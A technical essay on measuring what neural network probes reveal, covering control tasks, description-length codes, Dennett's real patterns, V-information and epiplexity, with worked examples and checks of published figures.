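*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only if it can detect position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so only position remains informative. The paper scores probes by the chance that they rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and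 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they detect something besides position.

A control can also be too easy to beat. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trains probes to track the state of simple computations, such as whether a sequence has so far contained an odd number of ones. Its control swaps whole series of labels between sequences. The control probes stay at 50% accuracy, while the real ones reach at least 99.97%. However, the swapped labels are unrelated to the sequences they are attached to, so even a probe with unlimited memory could not predict them for a new sequence. Selectivity then equals accuracy above the baseline. It confirms that the activations depend on the property but does not measure how much a probe can memorize.

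### Untrained networks

Another baseline keeps the real labels and replaces the trained network with one with random weights. If a probe does equally well on both networks, its success does not come from the network's training. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained recurrent network on top of ELMo's trained word embeddings. A linear probe on its output reached 96.3% accuracy on the real tags, with a selectivity of 20.6. Linear probes on ELMo's two trained layers reached 97.2% and 96.6% accuracy.

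*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property being probed. By this standard, the untrained network's selectivity would mean that it encodes part of speech. But the embeddings beneath it were trained and may already group nouns together, so a probe can be selective without finding anything that the later layers learned.

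In 2018 experiments described by Hewitt and Liang, Zhang and Bowman found that probes could tag parts of speech almost as well using untrained networks as trained ones. The trained networks had a clear advantage only when the probes had less training data. With enough examples, a probe can learn to extract the same information even when it is arranged less helpfully.

On harder tasks the gap is often large even with plenty of data. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) probed language models for the answers to logic puzzles before the models had written anything. On the hardest true-or-false questions about chains of syllogisms, where guessing would give 50%, probes scored 92.44% on a trained Qwen model and 51.72% on a randomly initialized one. On the multiple-choice version, where guessing gives 25%, the random model reached between 35% and 57%, contrary to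 the paper's claim that it does no better than guessing the most frequent answer. The trained model scored at least 89% on this version, but part of that score evidently did not depend on training.

### Can a small probe store the labels?

Zhang and colleagues also argue from the size of the probe. Suppose the network encodes nothing about the task, so that the N training labels are like N fair coin flips, with N bits of entropy. Suppose also that the probe's trained parameters can hold at most P bits. All the probe's information about the labels has to be in those parameters, so its predictions carry at most P bits about the labels, and at least N − P bits of uncertainty remain.

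The next step turns remaining uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. Let h(a) be the entropy of a yes-or-no variable with probabilities a and 1 − a. If predictions are right with average frequency a, the remaining uncertainty is at most h(a) bits per label, so h(a) ≥ 1 − P/N. A standard inequality (Pinsker's) also gives h(a) ≤ 1 − (2/ln 2)(a − ½)². Putting these together,

expected training accuracy ≤ ½ + √((ln 2 / 2) × P/N).

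A probe that could hold only 1,000 bits would get at most about 63% of 20,000 random labels right. Much higher accuracy would show that some information about the labels came from the network.

However, Zhang and colleagues never give P a value, and even a linear probe can store many bits. They repeat some of their experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 entries. A linear probe with one weight per entry can fit any yes-or-no labels on 4,096 linearly independent activations, because this amounts to solving 4,096 equations in 4,096 unknowns. P is therefore at least 4,096 bits. With 20,000 examples, the bound then allows a training accuracy of about 77% on random labels. Their actual probe also trains some of the model's input embeddings, which raises P further. Once P passes 0.72 × N, or about 14,400 bits here, the bound reaches 100% and no longer rules out any accuracy.

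The bound also covers only training accuracy, whereas the reported scores come from held-out questions, on which stored labels are useless. A more serious possibility is that the probe learned a rule for computing the answers, which can be much shorter than the list of labels. A short program can compute the answers to logic puzzles from the puzzles themselves, so the answers are not random given the puzzles. A linear probe probably cannot carry out this computation, but the reason is its linear form rather than the number of bits it can hold. The comparison with random networks is better evidence because it uses the same kind of probe on the same questions.

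### Sending labels to Bob

Counting the bits in a probe is still useful, and *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) makes that count part of the measure. Suppose Alice has a set of activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, she could send each of n labels in log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels. If they already shared a trained probe, she could send a label y for activation x in −log₂ p(y | x) bits, so the message would be as long as the probe's total cross-entropy. But Bob has no trained probe, and giving him one takes more bits. The description length is the total number of bits for the labels and the probe.

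The variational code pays for the probe explicitly. Before looking at the data, Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution α over the probe's weights θ. Training produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that must have an exact value and wide for those that hardly matter. The total length is

KL(β ‖ α) − average over θ from β of Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to encode the labels. Suppose the prior spreads one weight evenly over 1,024 values. Specifying the weight takes log₂(1,024/256) = 2 bits if any of 256 neighbouring values would work, and 10 bits if only one would. A weight that the probe doesn't need can keep its prior distribution, which takes no bits. Training minimizes the sum of both terms, so the probe becomes more complex only if this saves more bits on the labels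 than it adds to the probe's description.

The online code never sends the weights. Alice and Bob agree on the form of the probe, its random starting weights and the training algorithm. Alice sends a first block of t₁ labels without using a probe. Both of them train on this block and get identical probes, so Alice can use hers to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all n labels. With blocks ending at t₁, t₂, …, t_S = n, the length is

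t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their activations),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to S − 1 and θᵢ are the weights after training on the first tᵢ labels. A probe that learns the property from few examples starts saving bits early. In Voita and Titov's experiments the first block held 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubled the total. Nobody transmits anything in practice, since the length can be computed from ordinary training runs.

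### Codes for ELMo

Voita and Titov reused Hewitt and Liang's data, control task and probe with two hidden layers. Each cell below shows the result for real tags, then for random tags, with code lengths in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, % | Variational code | Online code |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 (word embeddings) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
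| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

On layer 1, the accuracies for real and random tags differ by less than six points, but the online code for random tags is more than five times as long.

Voita and Titov also report a compression of 53 for the real tags on this layer, which is easy to check. The training set has 950,028 labels. At log₂ 45 ≈ 5.49 bits each, sending them without a probe takes about 5,217,000 bits, or 5,095 kilobits of 1,024 bits. Dividing this by the 96 kilobits needed with the probe gives 53. The same calculation gives 9.9 for the random tags. With the probe, the real tags take about 0.10 bits per label and the random tags 0.56.

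Alice could achieve some of the savings in a compression of 53 without the activations. Compression is measured against a code that treats all 45 tags as equally likely, and she could beat that code just by giving common tags shorter codewords. The entropy of the tags would be a fairer baseline.

The variational code also shows how much of the probe each task requires, because training removes units that don't reduce the total description length. On layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers started with 1,000 units each. After training, 55 units remained in the first and 35 in the second for the real tags, compared with 272 and 260 for the random tags. This addresses the earlier doubt about selectivity, because the real task did not require the probe to memorize many words, even though it could have.

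Code length also separates trained networks from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. In another set of experiments, Voita and Titov kept ELMo's embeddings and randomized the weights in the layers above. On part-of-speech tagging, the trained first layer reached 97.8% accuracy with an online code of 192 kilobits, and the random first layer reached 95.7% with 294 kilobits. The embeddings alone needed 462 kilobits, so mixing in context saved 168 kilobits even with random weights, compared with 270 with trained weights. Voita and Titov say the random model gains at most half as much from context as the trained model, which is true of the online code's compression ratios but not of the bits saved on this task.

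### What the number mixes together

The layer 0 results show why code length cannot be taken as a measure of dependence. Layer 0 gives each word its own vector, whatever the context, so its activations in effect identify the word. The word fully determines its random tag but not always its real tag, since "love" can be a noun or a verb. The activations therefore leave less uncertainty about random tags, and accuracy is higher for them, at 96.3% against 93.7%. Yet the online code is longer for random tags, at 302 kilobits against 173 for real tags. Accuracy correctly reflects which tag the word determines more fully, although Voita and Titov say that accuracy gets this case wrong and description length gets it right. The shorter code for real tags shows that they are easier to learn.

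Splitting cross-entropy into conditional entropy and KL, as for the bound on mutual information, makes the mixture explicit. After the first block, the expected cost of each block is

number of labels × [H(T | R) + KLᵢ],

where KLᵢ belongs to the probe trained on the labels sent so far and tends to fall as the probe learns. For random tags on layer 0, H(T | R) is zero, so all 302 kilobits are the cost of learning. Most of this is unavoidable. When a word appears for the first time nobody can predict its random tag, whereas the real tag of a new word is often clear from its ending or from similar words.

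Each term's contribution depends on the number of labels. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) plot a probe's loss against the number of training examples. If Alice and Bob retrain after every label, the length of the online code is the area under this curve, so it keeps growing as long as any uncertainty about the labels remains. The ranking of two representations by code length can therefore reverse as the dataset grows.

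Their example uses strings of 100 random bits, with a label that depends on whether a fixed but unknown subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the label itself with a 10% error rate, and the other is the raw string. Given the noisy label, each true label takes h(0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits to send from the start. Given the raw strings, Bob can treat each example as an equation for the unknown subset. A label that doesn't follow from earlier examples takes one bit to send, and there can be only 100 of these, after which he predicts every label perfectly. The first 100 labels therefore take 47 bits with the noisy label and nearly 100 with the raw strings, while the first 1,000 take 469 and 100. A learner that doesn't solve equations might keep needing about one bit per raw string forever, so the training procedure can reverse the ranking, as the number of examples does.

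Whitney and colleagues propose a measure called surplus description length. It adds up a probe's loss above the true conditional entropy, which no probe can eliminate, over an endless series of examples. In practice nobody knows that entropy, so the researcher picks a tolerated loss ε and counts only the loss above it. A simpler version counts how many examples a probe needs to reach ε. These measures no longer depend on the size of the dataset, but they still depend on how the probe learns, and the researcher has to justify ε.

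Description length also depends on the prior and the choice of code. Voita and Titov report that their two codes agree and that the results are stable across ten probe settings and several random seeds, whereas the ranking of layers by accuracy can change from one seed to the next. The codes do agree on large differences, such as that between real and random tags, but they can conflict on small ones. When the task is to label names of people and places, the variational code is shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2 (27 kilobits against 30), but the online code is slightly shorter for layer 2 (26 against 27). The same reversal occurs for relations between nouns. Neither code is the correct one, since each gives the number of bits needed to send the labels by a particular method.

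### Dennett's real patterns

Accounts of natural information do not distinguish between a connection Bob can learn from ten examples and one that takes him a million. On Dretske's account, an activation that identifies a word also determines its random tag, and the only possible objection is that a researcher's list of tags is not a lawful connection. On a graded account that requires only probabilistic dependence within a population, the activation carries information about random tags at least as well as about real ones.

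Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) is a closer match, though it comes from a different part of philosophy. Dennett wanted to explain in what sense beliefs are real, and began with simpler patterns. He printed frames of 900 black or white dots that formed five black squares, with varying amounts of noise. Any frame can be sent dot by dot in 900 bits, which Dennett calls sending the bit map. A frame with little noise has a shorter description, "ten black, ten white" and so on, followed by a list of exceptions. On Dennett's criterion, a pattern is real if the data have some description more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can come up with it.

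The variational code has the same structure. The probe serves as the rule, and the bits used to encode the labels correct its mistakes. If the probe's probabilities are good, these corrections take fewer bits than a plain list of exceptions. If a quarter of a frame's 900 dots are wrong, listing the 225 exceptions at about ten bits each takes far more than 900 bits. A code that exploits the error rate needs only 900 × h(0.25) ≈ 730 bits, so the frame still has a real pattern.

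Dennett's criterion also explains what is wrong with the random tags. He considers a system that gives each possible frame its own name, and points out that the names would have to be 900 bits long, which saves nothing. Names are the least efficient way to express a generalization. Similarly, a probe that memorizes random tags has to store a separate fact for each word, because no rule shortens the list.

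Even so, the random tags pass Dennett's test. Their compression of 9.9 is well above 1, partly because each word keeps its tag every time it appears, which is a genuine regularity in the data. The real tags differ in having a much shorter description. The criterion therefore has to come in degrees when applied to probing, and the degree depends on the baseline and the amount of data.

Dennett also allows inexact descriptions. For some purposes it is enough to say that a frame shows the squares with 25% noise, without listing which dots are wrong. Similarly, Whitney and colleagues' tolerance ε ignores any probe loss below a chosen level. Dennett treats simple high-level models as compressed versions of a system's detailed behaviour. *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) questions whether compression can support Dennett's account, arguing that the way data scientists actually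 work complicates this view of models.

Probing compresses labels for someone who already has the activations, so the relevant pattern lies in the relation between the two. Martínez and a co-author work in Dennett's tradition but base their criterion on conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces one set of data when given another. This is the ideal form of what Alice and Bob do. A short code from an actual probe proves that a short description exists, but a long code is much weaker evidence that none does, because the probe and its training may have missed a better description.

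The ideal form hardly distinguishes between layers, however. If a short program gets the labels from the activations of layer 8, another program can get them from layer 2 by first computing layers 3 to 8. The extra length depends only on the size of those layers, so it adds almost nothing per label when there are enough labels. Dennett points out that the squares in his frames become invisible to us when the same dots are written as hexadecimal digits, although the pattern is still there. Similarly, part of speech can be a real pattern in layer 2 that a small probe cannot find. Voita and Titov's codes distinguish between layers because they restrict the probe's form and how it is trained.

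## Information usable by a limited decoder

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as the amount of uncertainty that the best decoder of a given form would remove. This definition restricts only the decoder's form, whereas description length also restricts its training. Two layers with the same mutual information can therefore differ in usable information, and computing on an activation can increase its usable information.

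### Predictive families

A predictive family V is the set of decoders that an observer may use. Each decoder assigns a probability to every label given an activation, and can also do so without one. For example, the linear probes for a layer form one family, and the probes with one hidden layer of 100 units form another.

The V-entropy of a property, H_V(T), is the lowest cross-entropy that decoders in V can achieve without an activation. The conditional V-entropy, H_V(T | R), is the lowest they can achieve with one. V-information is the difference:

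I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R).

Strictly speaking, each "lowest" value is an infimum, which the decoders may approach without any of them reaching it.

Xu and colleagues place one condition on V, which they call optional ignorance. If some decoder in V outputs the probabilities P for some activation, V must also contain a decoder that outputs P for every activation and when given no activation. Linear probes meet this condition because setting all the weights to zero makes the output depend only on the constant vector b.

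The condition prevents two errors. Without it, an irrelevant activation could force the decoder to make worse predictions, which would make V-information negative. If the decoder can ignore its input, it can make the same best prediction with an activation as without one, so H_V(T | R) never exceeds H_V(T). The second error is crediting an activation with information that was available without it. Suppose 10% of subjects are plural, and the decoders must give singular and plural equal probability without an activation but can output any probabilities with one. Then an activation that never changed would seem to carry 1 − 0.469 ≈ 0.53 bits about number, because receiving any input would let the decoder give singular a probability of 90%. Under optional ignorance, an activation that is independent of the property has zero V-information, so positive V-information implies statistical dependence.

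### From mutual information to explained variance

If V contains every possible decoder, the best one outputs the true probabilities and V-information equals mutual information.

Another special case is linear regression. Let the property be a number, such as a word's depth in the parse tree of its sentence, and let each decoder predict a bell curve of fixed variance ½ centred on a linear function of the activation. The negative natural logarithm of this curve's height at the true value is the squared error plus a constant. Without an activation, the best decoder centres the curve on the mean, so its average loss is the variance of the property plus the constant. With an activation, the loss is the mean squared error of the best linear regression plus the same constant. The V-information is therefore

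variance − mean squared error = R² × variance,

where R² is the share of the variance that the regression explains. If the variance is 4 and the mean squared error is 1, R² is 0.75 and the V-information is 3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Halving every depth would leave R² unchanged but reduce the V-information to 0.75 nats, because the bell curve keeps its width. The measure can compare layers for one property, but the number of nats depends on the units.

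For linear probes with a softmax output, the vector b can match any label frequencies, so H_V(T) equals the ordinary entropy H(T). V-information is then H(T) minus the cross-entropy of the best linear probe. The same subtraction gave a lower bound on mutual information, so a researcher can reuse that experiment. Even if a linear probe gives a poor bound on mutual information, it is the right probe for measuring linear V-information. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best probe of any size no longer applies, because the probe's size is now part of what the researcher is measuring.

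With other families, V-information can exceed mutual information. Suppose an activation reveals the result of a fair coin toss, but every decoder in V must give one side a probability of 0.99. Without the activation, the loss is 0.0145 bits half the time and 6.64 bits the other half, or 3.33 bits on average. With it, the loss is always 0.0145 bits. The V-information is therefore 3.31 bits, although a coin toss has only one bit of entropy. Adding a decoder that always answers fifty-fifty lowers the V-information to 0.99 bits. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging V cannot raise the V-entropy, with or without the activation, but the difference between the two entropies can fall, as it does here. Before comparing two families, a researcher should check that both can match the label frequencies.

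### Two bits, one bit and none

A small example shows how usable information differs from mutual information. Let X be a pair of independent fair bits, x₁ and x₂, each +1 or −1. Let Y be the one-hot encoding of X, a list of four numbers with a 1 in the position for the combination that occurred and 0 elsewhere. Let Z be whether the two bits differ. The decoders are linear with a softmax output.

Without X, the best prediction of Y gives each combination a probability of ¼, which costs 2 bits. With X, a decoder can give the combination (c₁, c₂) the score k(c₁x₁ + c₂x₂) for some positive k. The correct combination scores 2k, the two with one wrong bit score 0, and the opposite one scores −2k. Softmax then gives the correct combination the probability

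e²ᵏ / (e²ᵏ + 2 + e⁻²ᵏ) = 1 / (1 + e⁻²ᵏ)².

The cross-entropy is 2 log₂(1 + e⁻²ᵏ), which is 0.37 bits for k = 1 and 0.007 bits for k = 3. It approaches zero as k grows, so X has 2 bits of V-information about Y.

Predicting Z from Y is just as easy. The decoder needs a large positive weight on the two positions where the bits differ and a large negative weight on the other two. Its cross-entropy also approaches zero, so Y has 1 bit of V-information about Z.

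When predicting Z from X, the decoder's score for "different" is a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + b. In each of the four cases, the loss is log₂(1 + eᵘ), where u is the score in favour of the wrong answer:

| x₁, x₂ | Correct answer | u |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | same | a₁ + a₂ + b |
| −1, −1 | same | −a₁ − a₂ + b |
| +1, −1 | different | −a₁ + a₂ − b |
| −1, +1 | different | a₁ − a₂ − b |

The four values of u add up to zero, whatever the weights. The function log₂(1 + eᵘ) is convex (its graph curves upward), so its average over the four cases is at least its value at the average, u = 0, which is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. No linear decoder can do better than a fifty-fifty guess, so X has 0 bits of V-information about Z.

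| From | To | Mutual information | Linear V-information |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| X | Y | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Y | Z | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| X | Z | 1 bit | 0 bits |

X and Y determine each other, so they have the same mutual information with Z, but converting X into Y raises the information about Z that a linear decoder can use from zero to one bit. This example proves that V-information can violate the data-processing inequality when the decoder is linear. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) remark in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that V-information can violate the inequality, but that the paper introducing it did not explicitly prove this.

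V-information is also asymmetric. Given Z, a linear decoder can divide its probability between the two values of X that are still possible, which reduces the uncertainty about X from 2 bits to 1. Z therefore has 1 bit of V-information about X, while X has none about Z.

The Othello network appears to be a real case of the same kind. Linear probes read "mine" and "yours" from it far better than black and white. A disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is, just as Z depends on the two bits.

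Pimentel and colleagues asked for a definition of "ease of extraction", and V-information is one candidate. It also restricts which functions can be used to decode an activation, a restriction missing from Dretske's notion of digital form.

### Chains of decoders

Dretske's xerox principle requires information to pass along a chain of signals. His own condition for carrying information satisfies the principle in this example, because if X is (+1, −1), it is certain which combination occurred and that the bits differ. The principle fails if "carries" means "makes usable to a linear decoder", because the decoder can get everything about Y from X and everything about Z from Y, but nothing about Z from X.

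The broken chains that Suppes was willing to accept were noisy. In this example every step is exact, and X still determines Z. The chain breaks because getting from X to Z through Y takes two linear decoders in sequence, which together form a network with a hidden layer, and that network is not in V.

Whether exact chains hold therefore depends on whether V is closed under composition, meaning that running one member of V on the output of another is always equivalent to running a single member of V. Functions computable in polynomial time, where the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length, have this property. If one such function gets B from C and another gets A from B, the two together get A from C in polynomial time. Linear probes and probes with a fixed number of hidden units lack this property.

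This matters when researchers infer one probing result from another. Suppose a linear probe can identify the word from each activation. A table that assigns one tag to each word is also a linear decoder if its input is the word in one-hot form. A linear probe may still be unable to predict the tags from the activations.

Dretske thought that information could not flow if the xerox principle failed. Usable information can still flow through a network when the principle fails, provided the network carries out the intermediate steps. If one layer computes Y, the next can get Z from Y with a linear map. A linear probe on X finds nothing about Z because it does not compute Y first.

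### Encrypted messages and one-way functions

Xu and colleagues illustrate the effect of computation with RSA, which encrypts messages with a public key and decrypts them with a private key. Someone with the public key and unlimited computing power can decrypt a message without the private key, for instance by encrypting every possible message until one matches. The encrypted and plain texts therefore have the same mutual information with any label, such as the topic of the message. But for a family of ordinary language-processing models, the encrypted text has almost no V-information about the topic, so decrypting it creates usable information.

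The same happens if V contains every polynomial-time function, assuming that RSA cannot be broken in polynomial time. V is then closed under composition, so chaining exact decoders from V gives another exact decoder in V. But decryption without the private key is not in V, and it can still add usable information. The data-processing inequality can therefore fail even when the xerox principle holds.

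Cryptography provides more extreme asymmetries than the one between X and Z. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but nobody knows a fast way to recover them from their product. If V contains only fast algorithms, the primes have far more V-information about the product than the product has about the primes. Finzi and colleagues measured a gap of this kind using a cellular automaton, a row of cells that repeatedly update according to their own states and those of their neighbours. The update rule, rule 30, is believed to be hard to reverse. They trained some transformers to use the starting row to predict the row eight updates later, and others to predict the starting row from the later one. The forward models reached the lowest possible loss, but the reverse models did not.

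Xu and colleagues ran an experiment on videos of two handwritten digits moving in a fully predictable way, so every pair of frames has the same mutual information, much like the layers of a network. V-information, computed with a family of neural image models, generally decreased as the frames got further apart, which was enough to recover their order up to a distance of about nine frames.

### Estimating V-information from data

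Researchers have only a sample, so they estimate V-information from the lowest average losses on that sample. Xu and colleagues prove that the estimate is probably close to the true value if the decoders' log-probabilities are bounded and V is not too flexible. They measure flexibility by how well the decoders' losses can match random plus and minus signs assigned to the examples, which shows how easily V can fit noise. For typical families, the possible error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

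The guarantee is loose in practice. Suppose no decoder gives any label a probability below e⁻¹⁰ (about 0.00005). With 100,000 labeled examples and 90% confidence, the part of the bound that does not depend on the family's flexibility is alone about 0.22 bits, roughly the total mutual information between the single unit and grammatical number. The limit on probabilities also rules out the ever larger weights in the example with X and Y, so a family that meets this limit would give slightly less than 2 bits.

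The theorem also assumes that training finds the best decoder in V. This is realistic for linear probes, whose cross-entropy has no local minima in which training could get stuck. There is no such assurance for families of large language models, as Frey and Ethayarajh (2026) point out in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*.

Mutual information is harder to estimate for high-dimensional variables. One estimator that Xu and colleagues discuss cannot return a value above the logarithm of the number of examples in a batch, which is 6 bits for a batch of 64. The variance of another grows at least exponentially with the true mutual information.

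### Limits on data and prior beliefs

V-information restricts which decoders an observer can use but assumes that the observer finds the best one. In Whitney and colleagues' example, the label depends on whether an unknown subset of 100 bits contains an odd number of ones. If V contains a decoder for each possible subset, the raw bit strings have a full bit of V-information about the label, but an observer who has seen no labels would still have to guess.

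Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, therefore also limit the decoder's data and prior beliefs. Their decoder is a Bayesian agent, which consists of a family of probability models and a prior distribution over the models' parameters. After N labelled examples, written d_N, the agent updates the prior by Bayes' rule and predicts new labels by averaging over the parameters that remain plausible. Bayesian mutual information is the difference between the agent's cross-entropies without and with the activation:

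I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N).

Bayesian mutual information can be negative because the predictions come from the agent's beliefs but the averages use the true probabilities. In a two-sided version of Pimentel and Cotterell's example, two coins are fair and independent, but the agent believes that they match with probability 2/3. Once it sees the first coin, its loss on the second is 0.585 bits when they match and 1.585 bits when they don't, or 1.085 bits on average. Without seeing the first coin, its loss would be 1 bit, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. An older definition also takes the averages over the agent's beliefs, which gives +0.082 bits because the agent expects to learn something. Gallistel and King, whom Pimentel and Cotterell quote, found the subjectivity of that definition "deeply unsettling".

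As N grows, Bayesian mutual information approaches ordinary mutual information if the agent's family includes the true distribution, under some technical conditions. If the family does not, it approaches the V-information for that family. Bayesian mutual information therefore describes the whole learning curve, including the limit that one of these older measures gives.

Pimentel and Cotterell plotted such curves for parts of speech and grammatical relations, with priors that made every curve start at zero. When examples were very scarce, agents given representations with many dimensions, such as BERT's, overfitted and predicted worse than agents given no representation. With the plentiful English data, ALBERT, a variant of BERT, made more information available than the other contextual models.

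These curves are closely related to the online code. If Alice and Bob use such an agent as their probe and retrain it after every label, they can expect the activations to save them a number of bits equal to the sum of the Bayesian mutual information at each step. A later gain can offset an early loss in this sum, so the total may not show the loss.

### Epiplexity

V-information and its Bayesian counterpart measure how well a limited observer can predict. Finzi and colleagues also measure how much structure the observer has to learn to do so. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a fixed running time, and choose the program P that minimizes

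length of P + expected bits needed to encode the data using P.

The second term, the time-bounded entropy, measures what still looks random. The length of P is called epiplexity, short for epistemic complexity.

A pseudorandom generator shows the difference. It is a short program that stretches a random k-bit seed into a much longer n-bit string, which no polynomial-time test can distinguish from random bits. The string's Shannon entropy is only k bits. For a polynomial-time observer without the seed, however, its time-bounded entropy is nearly n bits and its epiplexity is close to a small constant, so the generator's computation has created apparent randomness but no structure that this observer could learn.

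Other computations create both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict the state of a 64-cell cellular automaton after 48 updates. Rule 15, which produces simple periodic patterns, gave low values of both. Rule 30 gave maximal time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, so the models learned almost nothing. Rule 54 gave moderate time-bounded entropy and high epiplexity, and the model's loss kept falling slowly as training continued.

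Epiplexity can be applied to probing by treating the labels as the data and giving the program the activations. Finzi and colleagues define this conditional version for cases such as predicting an image's label from the image. The program is then the probe, and the two terms correspond to those of Voita and Titov's variational code. High epiplexity is desirable in training data, because a model may be able to reuse the structure it learns on other tasks, but it is undesirable in probing, where a long program means that the probe has to do much of the work. Finzi and colleagues draw a similar contrast with Whitney and colleagues' surplus description length, which is best when low. Surplus description length is close to Finzi and colleagues' quick estimate of epiplexity, the area under a model's loss curve above its final loss.

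Finzi and colleagues object that V-information limits only the time needed to run a decoder, not the time needed to find it, so they limit both together. For probing, a limit on running time alone may be too generous, because a general program can check in a few steps whether two bits differ. This measure therefore hardly distinguishes X from Y as sources of information about Z. Finzi and colleagues allow a narrower class of functions in place of the time limit, but someone then has to choose that class, just as someone has to choose V.

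### Objectivity and the choice of V

Natural information is supposed to exist without an interpreter. Dretske held that it is there "whether or not anyone appreciates this fact or knows how to extract it". V-information, however, depends on which decoders are allowed. X has 0 bits of V-information about Z for a linear probe and 1 bit for a probe with a suitable hidden layer, and the experimenter chooses the probe.

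Some researchers train representations to hide a sensitive attribute, such as race or gender, by penalizing a second network's success in predicting it. On three standard datasets, Xu and colleagues found that such representations generally hid the attribute well from the kind of network used in training but leaked more to other kinds. Frey and Ethayarajh call V-information "observer-relative" and use separate families for people and machines. They estimate that, after the release of ChatGPT, Etsy product listings gained 0.143 bits of machine-usable information about whether an AI agent would select the product. A study with human participants found little or no change in the information people could use.

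A relative quantity can still be objective. Salt dissolves in water but not in oil, and a chemist's choice of solvent doesn't change that. Similarly, the experimenter chooses which fact to measure by choosing V and the population of sentences, but once these are fixed, the V-information is fixed too, whatever anyone believes about it.

This reply answers the charge of subjectivity but not the charge of arbitrariness. Suppose a layer gives every sentence in a population a different activation. One could define a family whose decoders start with a table that maps each activation to its sentence's correct label. Relative to that family, information about the labelled property is fully usable, even if the network has random weights. This is objective but uninteresting, because the table already contains the labels. The solubility of salt in water matters because oceans and bodies are full of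 water. We need a comparable reason to care about a family V, such as a match with what later layers of the network can compute.

### What a receiver knows and what it can compute

Another defence of V-information is that Dretske himself made information relative to the receiver, through the knowledge k in his definition. In his chess example, a player learns that an opponent's knight is not on a certain square. The message also carries the information that the knight is on a second square, but only for a player who already knows that the rest of the squares it could have moved to are occupied. Dretske insists that information is still objective.

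The chess example shows that information can be both relative and objective, but k and V make it relative in different ways. The knowledge in k changes the probabilities. The signal carries everything that has probability 1 given k and the signal, however long it would take to work out. V leaves the probabilities unchanged and restricts what a decoder can do with the signal.

Encryption shows that the information a receiver has can differ from the information it can use. An RSA public key determines a working private key, though finding it may take an enormous amount of computation. For a receiver who knows the public key, learning that private key rules out no possibilities and so provides no information in Dretske's sense, but it makes the encrypted text readable. A one-time pad instead combines the message with a secret random key of the same length. The encrypted text alone is statistically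 independent of the message, so no amount of computing power can recover the message from it, and learning the key does change the probabilities of the possible messages.

Knowledge can sometimes make up for a lack of computing power. If a receiver knows that x₁ is +1, Z depends only on x₂, and a linear decoder can predict it perfectly. A different linear decoder works when x₁ is −1. The receiver has to use its knowledge of x₁ to choose between the two decoders. Adding a second copy of x₁ to the input would not help, because the decoder already has it. Similarly, a linear probe trained only on Othello positions where Black is to move could read colour as well as it reads "mine", because the two sets of labels are the same on those positions.

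*Financial Epiplexity* (2026), which applies the measure to financial markets, gives another example. A model can learn a lot from even a deterministic simulator of market crises, because it receives only the simulated paths and must infer the rules that generated them. If the model also receives the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the paths given that code can fall sharply, even though the model's computing budget is the same.

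The training data in Bayesian mutual information limit the receiver in yet another way. Dretske's k contains facts about the possibilities at the source, such as which squares are occupied, but not experience in reading the signal. On his view, a fuel gauge carries information about the tank even for someone who has never learned what the pointer means. His definition is therefore a precedent for making information relative to a receiver, but not for making it relative to the receiver's computing power or training.

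Scarantino's graded account makes information relative to background data and does not require it to be mind-independent, so it may accommodate a receiver's evidence more easily. But it still defines information by changes in probability. The probability that the bits differ is ½ before learning X and either 0 or 1 afterwards, so X carries information about Z on this account as well as on Dretske's. The V-information of zero means only that a linear decoder cannot use that information.

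## Information beyond a baseline

A probe on multilingual BERT's activations picks the right part of speech for 95% of the words in an English test set. A probe that receives only the word's fastText embedding, a vector that stays the same in every sentence, is right for 90% of the words, and one that receives only an arbitrary code for each word is right for 85%. Accuracy and usable information both count everything a decoder can get from an activation, including what it could easily have got elsewhere. Researchers therefore compare activations with a baseline, something simpler that already predicts the property fairly well.

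### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues compute their baseline from the activation. A control function c takes an activation R and returns something simpler, c(R), such as the word at that position. The labels stay the same, unlike in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which keep the activations and replace the labels with random ones. If no two words in context share an activation, each activation identifies the word it came from, so the control function can replace that word with any code. Pimentel and colleagues try fastText embeddings, one-hot vectors and fixed random vectors.

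The gain is the mutual information that the activation has beyond the baseline:

gain = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R).

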